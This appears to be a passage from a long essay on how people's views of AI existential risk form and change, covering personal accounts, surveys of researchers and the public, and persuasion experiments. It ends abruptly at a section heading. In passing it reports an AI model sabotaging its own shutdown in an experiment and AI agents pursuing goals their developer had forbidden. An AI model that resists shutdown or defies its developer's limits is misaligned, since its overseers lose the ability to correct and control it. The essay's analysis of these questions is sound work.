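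Paul Christiano published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026) in September, the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He now fears a loss of control so soon because capabilities are advancing quickly and alignment slowly, and he doesn't describe being surprised by any one thing. He thinks AI systems could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years, and that if this set off an intelligence explosion, the next six months could bring more progress in algorithms than roughly the past nine years. He also writes that it had long seemed possible in theory for training by reward to lead agents to undermine human control, and that recent incidents suggest the problem is real.

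Christiano puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which implies that the second and third years are each somewhat more dangerous than the first. These figures don't show whether he has become more pessimistic overall, because his 2023 estimates covered the ten years after people build powerful AI. He already took the danger seriously in 2023, and that February he gave a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. People who had followed him for years disagreed about how much his views had changed. One commenter on the statement remembered him as the field's main optimistic alternative to Yudkowsky, while another quoted a 2016 post in which he was already "extremely unhappy" about the risk. The clearest change is in how soon he expects trouble. He responded by joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and the committee that oversees safety, because he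 thought OpenAI could do a lot to reduce the risk.

### Accounts with other endings

Some people read the arguments and change their views only slightly. In *Human behavior is an intuition-pump for AI risk*, the founder of Lossfunk, an AI lab, describes being unsure whether AI could threaten humanity's existence before reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterward, the founder's p(doom) was "definitely non-zero," which could mean almost any probability.

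The founder does identify the assumption that changed. They had thought that a highly intelligent system would choose sensible goals, and the book persuaded them that intelligence doesn't guarantee this. An experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown also made them "sit up." But they weren't convinced that AI would seize power without warning, and they rejected the book's call for a total ban on AI research, preferring more experiments. They were least certain whether training would produce drives, such as self-preservation, strong enough to threaten humanity, so someone who wanted to change their mind further, in either direction, could start with that question.

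A data scientist in Finland read a lot about the danger from advanced AI but ended up with no view. She first heard about it in the late 2010s through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and takes existential risk from AI very seriously. At first she told herself that she knew too little to judge, and later that she wasn't talented enough to help anyway. In 2021 she read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which made her take the danger less seriously, partly because of a passage about AI systems built by aliens in other universes. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* seemed more credible to her, but still far from any technology she knew. She then took a course on AI safety, where she noticed herself imitating the way the other participants talked and feeling relieved after each session that nobody had found her out.

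By 2022 she had concluded that more reading wouldn't help much, because both answers frightened her. If the danger was real, almost everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong. If it wasn't, a movement she loved had made an enormous mistake, and she might have to leave it. She asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she decided AI risk wasn't important, and they said they would. That helped, but she still had no opinion. She planned to look for someone who would explain their thinking and listen to hers.

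*AI Safety* (2024) is a machine-learning researcher's account of a conversation with Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre, two safety advocates who had invited skeptics to talk. The researcher had heard little of the case for existential risk before then. All three mostly agreed about what AI could do at the time, but the researcher doubted that a machine could far outperform an organized group of people, and expected AI systems to have some of the same trouble working together as people do. The researcher also thought the case for existential risk seemed to depend on AI having a kind of consciousness unlike a human's. It doesn't, since a system can pursue a harmful goal without being conscious, and clearing this up might have made the conversation more useful.

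The researcher stayed skeptical for a reason many people share. Few of the important questions can be tested in advance, and the researcher had never studied the philosophical ones, so they gave weight to what experts in philosophy and computer science generally believed. But Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun are all such experts, and they disagree. Someone who defers to experts still has to choose which ones to trust, and may do so without noticing. The researcher kept reading and found Richard Ngo's introduction to the subject even-handed, but still questioned some of its claims.

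Bengio has since become less worried. In January 2026 he told Fortune's Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because of his research at LawZero, a nonprofit he had launched the previous June (*AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that makes honest predictions, has no goals of its own, and could oversee more autonomous systems. He said a line of thinking, rather than a single breakthrough, had persuaded him. He still feared that somebody could use even a safe system as "a tool of domination," and acknowledged that few people who focus on catastrophic risk shared his confidence.

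Anyone who counted Bengio's alarm in 2023 as evidence should also count his later hope, though it has weaknesses as evidence. The system was still a research project, and Bengio leads an organization built around the idea, so he has reasons to believe in it, just as he once had reasons to believe his earlier work was harmless. The interview also took place six months before the Hugging Face incident. And although Bengio had become more hopeful that researchers could solve the problem, he still believed the problem was real.

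### How the routes compare

The table sorts the eight accounts by what each person says made them more worried. "Main" marks the biggest influence and "part" a smaller one. The entries are judgments, since people seldom rank their own reasons.

| Account | Argument | Surprise at capabilities | Incident or test result | Trusted people | Barrier removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2023 | part | main | – | part | part (self-image) |
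| Hinton, 2023 | part | main | – | – | part (job, for speaking out) |
| Hofstadter, 2023 | – | main | – | – | – |
| Founder of Lossfunk | main | – | part | – | – |
| AI safety worker, 2026 | part | part | main | – | part (emotional) |
| Gans, 2026 | part | – | main | part | – |
| Cotra, 2026 | – | – | main | – | – |
| Christiano, 2026 | part | main | part | – | – |

Only the founder of Lossfunk had a change of view mainly because of an argument, and the change was small. But arguments mattered in other accounts too. Bengio read Russell's book about four years before he acted, and the safety worker read Yudkowsky's list about four years before the incident. In both cases, they had already read an argument that explained the later event. Without Russell's book, Bengio might have seen the progress in 2023 as only good news, as many people did.

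The same argument can also affect readers very differently. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* swayed the founder of Lossfunk, who had been unsure, but seemed silly to the safety worker, who had accepted a version of its argument years before. *Superintelligence* put off the Finnish data scientist, but she looked for people who had worked in machine learning before joining the field and found three, all of whom named the book as a major influence. So someone whose favorite book fails to persuade a friend learns something about the friend but little about the argument.

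Surprise at capabilities and surprise at an incident support different parts of the case for worry. In 2023 Bengio and Hinton mostly changed their minds about when machines would match people. In 2026 Gans and the safety worker learned that AI agents would pursue a goal in ways their developer had forbidden. Someone who already expected both would have little reason to change their view. Cotra's account is consistent with this, since what surprised her was the scale and the details. None of these people had seen an AI system resist a determined attempt to stop it, so the last step in the argument still rests on reasoning.

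The table probably understates the influence of other people, because it is more flattering to say that evidence changed your mind than that your friends did. Gans read the investigators' report, but he also recommended another writer's account of it and quoted a third writer's summary. The safety worker had become less alarmed partly from listening to respected people with moderate views. Only the skeptical machine-learning researcher treats expert agreement as a main reason for a belief, but the worried are not obviously more independent in their thinking.

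Removing a barrier to worrying differs from the other routes because it gives a person no new information about AI. Bengio's wish to think well of himself may explain why he ignored the danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real. Fears that keep people worried may likewise explain their views, but they aren't evidence about whether the danger is real. The Finnish data scientist was unusual in acknowledging that she would lose some standing with one group or another whatever she concluded.

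### The limits of testimony

People tidy their memories as they retell them, and Bengio's many accounts of becoming worried differ. In his August 2023 essay, he wrote that he first responded to ChatGPT by looking for mistakes, and that his concern "gradually grew" over the winter and spring. TIME, which interviewed him the same month, described his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral". In January 2026 he told Goldman that the problem "exploded in my face" when he thought about his children's future, and that he had started to understand catastrophic risk roughly three years earlier. According to the essay, he had understood the argument since about 2019. These accounts may all be sincere and partly right. But a reader who saw only the last one would think that love for his family had changed Bengio's mind, while in the essay he gives at least as much weight to how well GPT-4 could reason.

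The accounts also suffer from a selection effect, because the people who write them are not typical of everyone who faced the same evidence. Someone who read about the Hugging Face incident and stayed exactly as worried as before has no change of mind to describe, and usually writes nothing. Even the two writers who remained unconvinced had special reasons to write, since one belonged to a movement that cared intensely about the question and the other had just taken part in a conversation meant to answer it. None of the people here went from real worry to thinking the case for it was weak. That could mean few people do, or that those who do don't announce it.

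A reversal can damage a person's standing with one group and raise it with another. When Hofstadter's interview reached readers who were already worried, one called it beautiful that great minds were willing to admit such mistakes. Gans gave up a position he had defended in public, which counts somewhat in favor of what he wrote, although the reversal also gave him something striking to say in his newsletter.

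People's jobs can influence what they say about AI risk in either direction. Some readers of Christiano's statement thought that joining OpenAI's board had softened it. In the discussion that followed, he confirmed publicly for the first time that he had signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement, which restricted criticism of the company. Silence from people bound by such agreements is therefore weak evidence that they aren't worried. But people whose work depends on the danger being real, like the safety worker, have a reason to keep believing in it.

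Several accounts can also depend on the same source. Gans was responding to a report that Cotra helped write, so if the investigators misread what the agents were doing, both Gans and Cotra would be wrong.

Sincerity also doesn't show that a belief is true. Hofstadter's depression is good evidence that he believed what he said, but it doesn't help us judge how soon machines will surpass people. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for closely related work, and we have no need to doubt that all three are sincere. Yet Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction is at least a thousand times LeCun's p(doom), so at least one of the two is very far from what the evidence supports.

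## Surveys and interviews: who is worried, and about what

Surveys can reach people whom first-person accounts leave out, because a researcher can ask thousands of people the same question, whether or not they have a story to tell. But surveys have their own selection effect, since most experts invited to take part don't respond. The answers also depend heavily on the question, which is why some groups have reported that AI researchers fear extinction and others have reported that they don't.

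### What 111 experts knew and believed

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so about 10% replied. Two thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Roughly ten were safety researchers, most of whom Field found through the fellowship that funded the study. He doesn't give the survey's dates, but he asked respondents to read a text that came out in June 2024, so they answered after that.

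Field asked people how far they agreed with nine statements. The most popular was "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks," with which 77% agreed (his summary says 78%). Yet 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated." Since the two figures add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of the participants must have agreed with both.

Their answers may be consistent. A structural engineer should be concerned about collapses even if she doesn't expect any particular bridge to fall and thinks the newspapers exaggerate the danger. So the 77% is the share who think the subject deserves professional attention, and the share who are personally worried could be much lower.

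Another 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field told participants to think of AGI as systems better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Someone could agree with this statement too and still want researchers to be concerned about catastrophes involving weaker systems.

Field also asked how well people knew certain AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to adopt some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Field reports in his summary that 21% had heard of it, but his detailed results show a higher share. In them, 21% knew it well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard the name.

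About 51% of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control on its own, more than twice the share who knew the term for this idea well. Many therefore accepted the idea without being very familiar with its name.

### Whether familiarity causes worry

The participants who knew these terms least were the least worried. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

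The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing the term instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that familiarity is associated with only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The link looks stronger for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people knew it that well, so the 15% is about four people.

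Even a stronger link wouldn't show that learning about AI safety makes people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Familiarity and worry could also both come from the people around them, since someone who works among safety researchers will learn their terms and may come to share their fears.

The few safety researchers in the sample may account for much of the link between familiarity and worry. Knowing the terms is part of their job, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. By a rough calculation, if they rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than other experts rated theirs, that gap alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18. There would then be little evidence that familiarity matters among the other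 experts. The correlation also wouldn't show whether the safety researchers became worried before or after they joined the field.

Individual cases don't follow a single order either. Bengio understood the argument years before it worried him, and the Finnish data scientist read widely without forming an opinion. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, and their views barely changed, but we can't infer the effect of years of familiarity from a few minutes of reading.

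Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning. A skeptic could argue that people worry because they don't understand how the systems work. That argument is no better than attributing skepticism to unfamiliarity, and anyone who rejects one should be suspicious of the other. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the public in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They write that scientists and policymakers have often blamed mistrust of a technology on ignorance, although social research has shown that this explanation is flawed.

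### What researchers name first

O'Donovan's team, at University College London (UCL), ran a much larger survey. They emailed 99,516 people whose AI papers had appeared online between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey was open from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and they analyzed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organizations.

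One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk came to 3.4%. The table gives the four largest categories and the others that could include a worry about advanced AI.

| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
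| Misuse | 9.9% | incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | AI spreading false or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human work |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | superintelligent or sentient systems |
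| Safety | 1.6% | unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

An answer about losing control of AI could have gone in any of the last five rows. Alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI and disempowerment add up to 10.4%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into two of them. That is about as many as named malicious use, the largest category. The UCL team combined some other categories, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. But combining the four categories about advanced AI would overcount fears of losing control or of catastrophe, because someone who thinks automation will make life less meaningful isn't predicting a catastrophe. The share whose greatest worry was losing control of AI, or a catastrophe caused by it, is probably between 3% and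 10%.

The team's own article, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not." The survey question can't support that answer, because someone who feared extinction almost as much as misinformation would still have named misinformation. Similarly, many homeowners who worry more about their mortgage than about a fire still insure against fire.

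The result does show that existential risk wasn't at the front of most researchers' minds, even though the best-known scientists in the field often talk about it. The paper came out in March 2026, but the result reflects views from the summer of 2024, two years before the Hugging Face incident.

Researchers' expectations about AGI were closely related to their worries. About 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. But people who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Believing that AI will become very powerful apparently makes some people more afraid of it, others more eager to have it, and perhaps some people both.

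Many researchers see both large risks and large benefits in AI. In the UCL survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a study in which Bao and colleagues classed 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists and 21.2% of the public as ambivalent, meaning that they saw high risks and high benefits.

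### Asking for a probability

The UCL team designed its open question partly in reaction to surveys like those of AI Impacts, a research group. Katja Grace, the researcher behind the waterfall example, led the group's surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 participants who had published at six leading conferences and journals. One question was about the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Half of those who answered said 5% or more.

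Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability left little room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the group behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

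AI Impacts replied that it had asked about extinction in four ways and that the medians were similar, at 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. This reasonably answers the charge that one loaded phrase produced the result. But the 10% was for extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, while the 5% covered the same outcomes from any advance in AI. The first event is part of the second, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a group with firm estimates wouldn't have answered like this. The reply also doesn't answer the UCL team's main objection, since every version asked for a number.

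Small differences in wording had a much larger effect on predictions of when machines would match people. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but of doing the same for every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend, and AI Impacts itself points out how much the answers differed. Any date quoted from this survey should therefore come with the question that was asked.

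Both methods can skew the answers. Grace's team asked about extinction directly, which may have made it seem more plausible. The UCL team let people raise any topic, but only one. The two surveys suggest that many researchers give extinction a small but real probability when asked, but that few think of it first. This fits another result from 2023, in which about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

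Researchers can also ask people for forecasts under a stated assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that a panel of experts thought AI was five times as likely to contribute to a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population if it advances rapidly as if it advances slowly. In the rapid case, the experts attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one. Questions like these are more useful than a single p(doom) because they show which beliefs people would have to change.

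The highest estimates come from people who work on the risk. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave their estimates. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. That median is five times the figure from 2023, but most of the gap probably comes from who was asked. These people had chosen to work on existential risk, been invited to the summit and agreed to publication. Their median is a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general, as a survey of people who write about AI hype would be. Concerned people also differ widely in their estimates. At least half of these specialists gave 25% or less, far below Yudkowsky's "more than 95%."

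### What should be done

People who agree about the risk can still disagree about policy. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% of researchers wanted research on reducing AI's risks to get higher priority, but they were divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better (The Decoder). In UCL's 2024 survey, 29% agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and about four in ten disagreed (Tech Brew, 2025).

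*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The result is unsurprising, since several chief executives had also called for a slowdown by then.

Opinion may well have moved from a divided field in 2023 to a majority for slowing down in 2026, but the survey questions are too different to show how far. Someone who rejects "as quickly as possible" may be content with the current speed, and the category "slowing or stopping" combines people who want a few more months of testing with people who want frontier development to end.

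A single person could answer all of these questions without contradiction. Imagine a researcher who builds software for reading medical scans and gives extinction from AI a 5% chance. They say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, because they consider 5% a lot. But when asked what worries them most, they name hospitals that trust faulty software, because they see this every week. They favor slowing down, since that would help with both problems. This researcher would count as concerned in Field's survey, fall outside the 3% in UCL's, and belong to the majority in November 2026.

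A colleague who also says 5% might want to go faster, because they hope AI will cure diseases or fear that another country will build it first. The two could learn more about each other by asking what each expects a slowdown to achieve than by comparing probabilities.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, including some serving in the US government. It invited them to compare the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI with the highest chance they would accept while still pushing for American leadership in the technology. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% thought the actual chance was at or above their own threshold. Because people tolerate different levels of risk, two people can give that answer with very different probabilities in mind.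 The 61% is therefore useless as an estimate of the danger, but it is a better guide than a median p(doom) to how many people think the danger should affect what the country does. The survey closed before the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, which its lead author expected would have influenced the answers.

### What longer interviews add

Surveys rarely show why people answer as they do. In March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts and asked what they thought of standard arguments for existential risk. According to Field, Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred material written by and for people in their field, with more technical detail and less philosophy. This offers another explanation for the unfamiliarity in Field's survey. Some experts may have come across the argument but stopped reading because they distrusted the way it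 was written.

Field also built his survey from these interviews. He used Anthropic's model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 transcripts, then turned the nine most common into the statements he tested. His list therefore came from what experts had said rather than what safety researchers imagined they would say, but it could be missing objections that became common only after ChatGPT.

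Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) held another set of interviews in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and spoke to 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

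Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most described a similar path, in which models become very good at programming, then take over parts of research under human direction, and eventually run whole projects themselves. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable of these systems for their own use. They mentioned that this would avoid helping competitors, and that computing power is scarce, so a company might prefer to use it for its own research. Others thought companies would have to sell these systems to show investors growing revenue.

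The interviewees disagreed about how fast this would go. People at frontier developers were more likely to expect explosive growth, while academics were more skeptical. Company researchers may know something that academics don't, because they use unreleased models and see how much of their own work those models can do. But they also work among people who expect rapid progress, and they have more to gain from that promise than academics do, because their employers' value depends on it. The interviews don't show how much each of these explains the difference, and the sample is small, with eleven current or former company researchers and nine academics.

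Although 20 of the 25 interviewees held this view, the interviews can't show what share of AI researchers hold it. The team found 7 people through published work on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, 8 through conference workshops, some on self-improving models, and 10 through professional contacts and recommendations. They also asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them, which helps to collect a range of arguments but not to count how common each one is. Field (2026) writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay on the same interviews, that researchers at top AI companies worry about automating their own job more than any other. A reader who sees only that sentence might take it as a finding about company researchers in general.

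Almost all the interviewees, including some who doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen soon, favored measures to make companies' work more transparent. They were split over "red lines," meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them.

### The public in the autumn of 2026

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), published on October 8, reports the results of a poll of Americans by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

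The eight in ten who called human control important may not all expect to lose it. Calling control important is easy, and few people on any side of the argument would disagree. About as many people gave the same importance to protecting workers, but only about half did so for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China, so people were not simply agreeing with everything. Still, we would learn more from a question that made them choose between control and something else they valued.

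We also can't tell from the answer about speed why people want AI to slow down. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press, worried most about losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. Theusch and Jacob Coxon might both say that AI is developing too fast, but a safety researcher who counted both as afraid of extinction would overestimate how many people share that fear.

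CBS News asked separately about slowing and stopping AI development. Its *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, a distinction that a combined figure for "slowing or stopping" hides. They were hopeful about scientific advances and concerned about jobs.

Other questions that month were about catastrophe. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) describes a Politico poll from the same week as evidence that most Americans believe the industry's warnings. But people can think something might happen without being terrified of it, as most drivers do about crashes. The poll also came within days of Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call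 for a slowdown.

Comparing concern across years requires surveys that use the same wording, which are rare. One sentence that has been reused is the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters polled by YouGov agreed with it. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the two results and warns that the groups, dates and settings differ. Harvard students may simply differ from voters, so the results don't show that concern almost halved in a year.

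### Why repeated polls don't show people changing their minds

Even a pollster who asks the same question of a new sample from the same population learns only how the overall balance of opinion has changed. Suppose 60% of people are worried one year and 64% the next. Perhaps 4% became worried and nobody stopped, or perhaps 24% became worried and 20% stopped. In the second case, almost half the population changed its mind. Someone who wants to know what persuades people needs to tell these cases apart, and can't do so with two separate samples.

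The population of AI researchers also changes quickly. Between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier. The questions were mostly identical, and ChatGPT had come out in between, so many researchers probably revised their views. The second survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but respondents from the new ones gave similar answers, so this is unlikely to explain the shift. Still, people publishing their first papers in 2023 had entered the field at a time of rapid progress. If they expected faster progress than their older colleagues did, their arrival would have moved the average forecast even if nobody had changed their mind.

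Low response rates cause a similar problem. If half the researchers in a field are worried and 10% of each half answer a survey, half the answers come from worried people. Suppose that after an alarming summer, 15% of the worried reply and still only 10% of the others. The worried now make up 60% of the answers, although nobody has changed their mind. The reverse could happen if exaggerated warnings annoyed skeptics enough to make them reply.

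Researchers have to ask the same people the same question twice to find out who changed their mind. They also have to know what those people saw or heard in between to find out why.

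## Experiments in changing minds about AI risk

Researchers have tested whether news articles, short written arguments, a public lecture and months of debate between opponents change people's minds about AI risk. People new to the subject often changed their views a little after a single article or talk. Those who already had a considered view hardly changed it, even when they could earn money by persuading the other side.

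### Articles, arguments and a lecture

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that aims to raise public awareness of the danger, ran some of the first of these tests. In April 2023 it showed seven news articles and videos to 350 Americans, 50 for each item. Before and after reading or watching one item, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose after every item, by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The biggest rise followed a TIME article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for shutting down AI development. In an earlier round with 500 American and Dutch participants, the average rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

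Neither round had a control group, such as people who read an unrelated article, so we can't tell how much of any change came from answering the same question twice. Participants could also easily guess what the experimenters hoped to see.

The observatory suggests that items from trusted outlets had more effect. But the outlets also ran different stories, and a Fox News video raised the average estimate about as much as a video from The Economist, which participants trusted more. Someone would have to show the same article under different outlets' names to separate the effect of trust from the effect of content.

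AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a more revealing test, although it calls the poll "small and scrappy." Participants gave their p(doom), read one of eleven short arguments and gave it again. Ten of the arguments were about danger, and the eleventh, a control, had the same introduction but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. In the main poll of 500 Americans, 65% kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The arguments about danger raised the average p(doom) by about 1.3 percentage points.

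The control did about as well as the real arguments, so much of the change in people's estimates was probably noise. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, ahead of two arguments about danger, and participants rated it the third most compelling. Estimates also changed more when people entered them with a slider, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice.

In an early round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, the overall shift was upward. The result of any study in which people hear only one side may therefore depend more on what the experimenter left out than on how good the argument is.

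The argument from expert opinion did worst. It was that experts gave a substantial probability to human extinction, such as 5%. But the median participant had started at 11%, so a typical participant who trusted the experts had a reason to lower their estimate. A commenter on the results suggested this explanation, and it is a good one. So a fall in p(doom) doesn't always show that an argument failed.

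The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured the effect of a longer event. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spent about 35 minutes answering counterarguments from a moderator, Greg Kestin, and took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the risk, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among these respondents, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

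Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This is roughly what the theory of updating predicts, since people learn little from an argument they already know. But the newcomers must have expected such a book to make a strong case. If they had allowed for that, a few should have found the case weaker than expected and become less worried.

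The audience was also unusual, because it had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Its average estimate beforehand was about 50%, compared with the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023. The study had no control group, and Soares and Kestin ran it on their own event. Respondents chose from only seven ranges, so moving up one range in the middle of the scale counted as a change of about 20 points.

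In his survey of AI experts, Field randomly assigned participants one of four texts. Three were by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a proper control, a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Agreement that the risks are overstated fell slightly afterward, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field suggests that people may have been defensive. That is possible, but only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

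| What people met | Who answered | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles and videos, April 2023 | 350 Americans | none | average estimate up 4 to 11 points |
| Short written arguments | 500 Americans | an argument about music | average estimate up about 1.3 points |
| Short texts for experts | 87 AI experts | a news article about AI | no clear change in agreement |
| Harvard lecture, March 2026 | 89 attendees | none | average estimate up about 6 points |

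The two studies with controls found the smallest effects, which is a reason to treat 11 points as an upper limit on what a single article does rather than as a typical result. The other results could still be real, because the materials differed and an hour-long event may well persuade people more than a paragraph does.

None of the four studies included a follow-up weeks later, so they don't show whether an article starts a lasting interest in the subject or loses its effect by the next morning. A longer experiment would need a control group even more, because opinion also changes for other reasons. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tracks the share of Americans who list AI, unprompted, among the three likeliest causes of human extinction. The share was 7% in December 2022, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey of 2026, after a summer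 of incidents. The observatory calls the measure rough. Still, an experimenter who showed people a video in the spring of 2026 and questioned them again in the autumn could have mistaken this rise for the video's effect.

### Which warnings people prefer

Some researchers test which warnings people find most compelling without testing whether the warnings change people's beliefs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Of the six themes the messages covered, jobs and children did best and existential risk did worst.

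The paper's summary calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics," but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The test can't show that warnings about extinction have no effect, because someone forced to choose between a message about their children and one about superintelligence may pick the first and still take the second seriously.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want public pressure for regulation, and they advise building that pressure around everyday concerns. That may work, but people can join a campaign to protect jobs without forming a view about losing control of AI.

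The events of 2026 gave campaigners a more concrete example. In July and August the consultancy Engagious played messages to groups of conservatives and liberals, who used a dial to record their reactions moment by moment. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and privacy, moving on to the Hugging Face incident, and only then raising catastrophe. It reports that this order worked with men and women of both ideologies. Focus groups can show that an audience will listen to an argument, but not how many people it would convince.

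### The tournament of 2022

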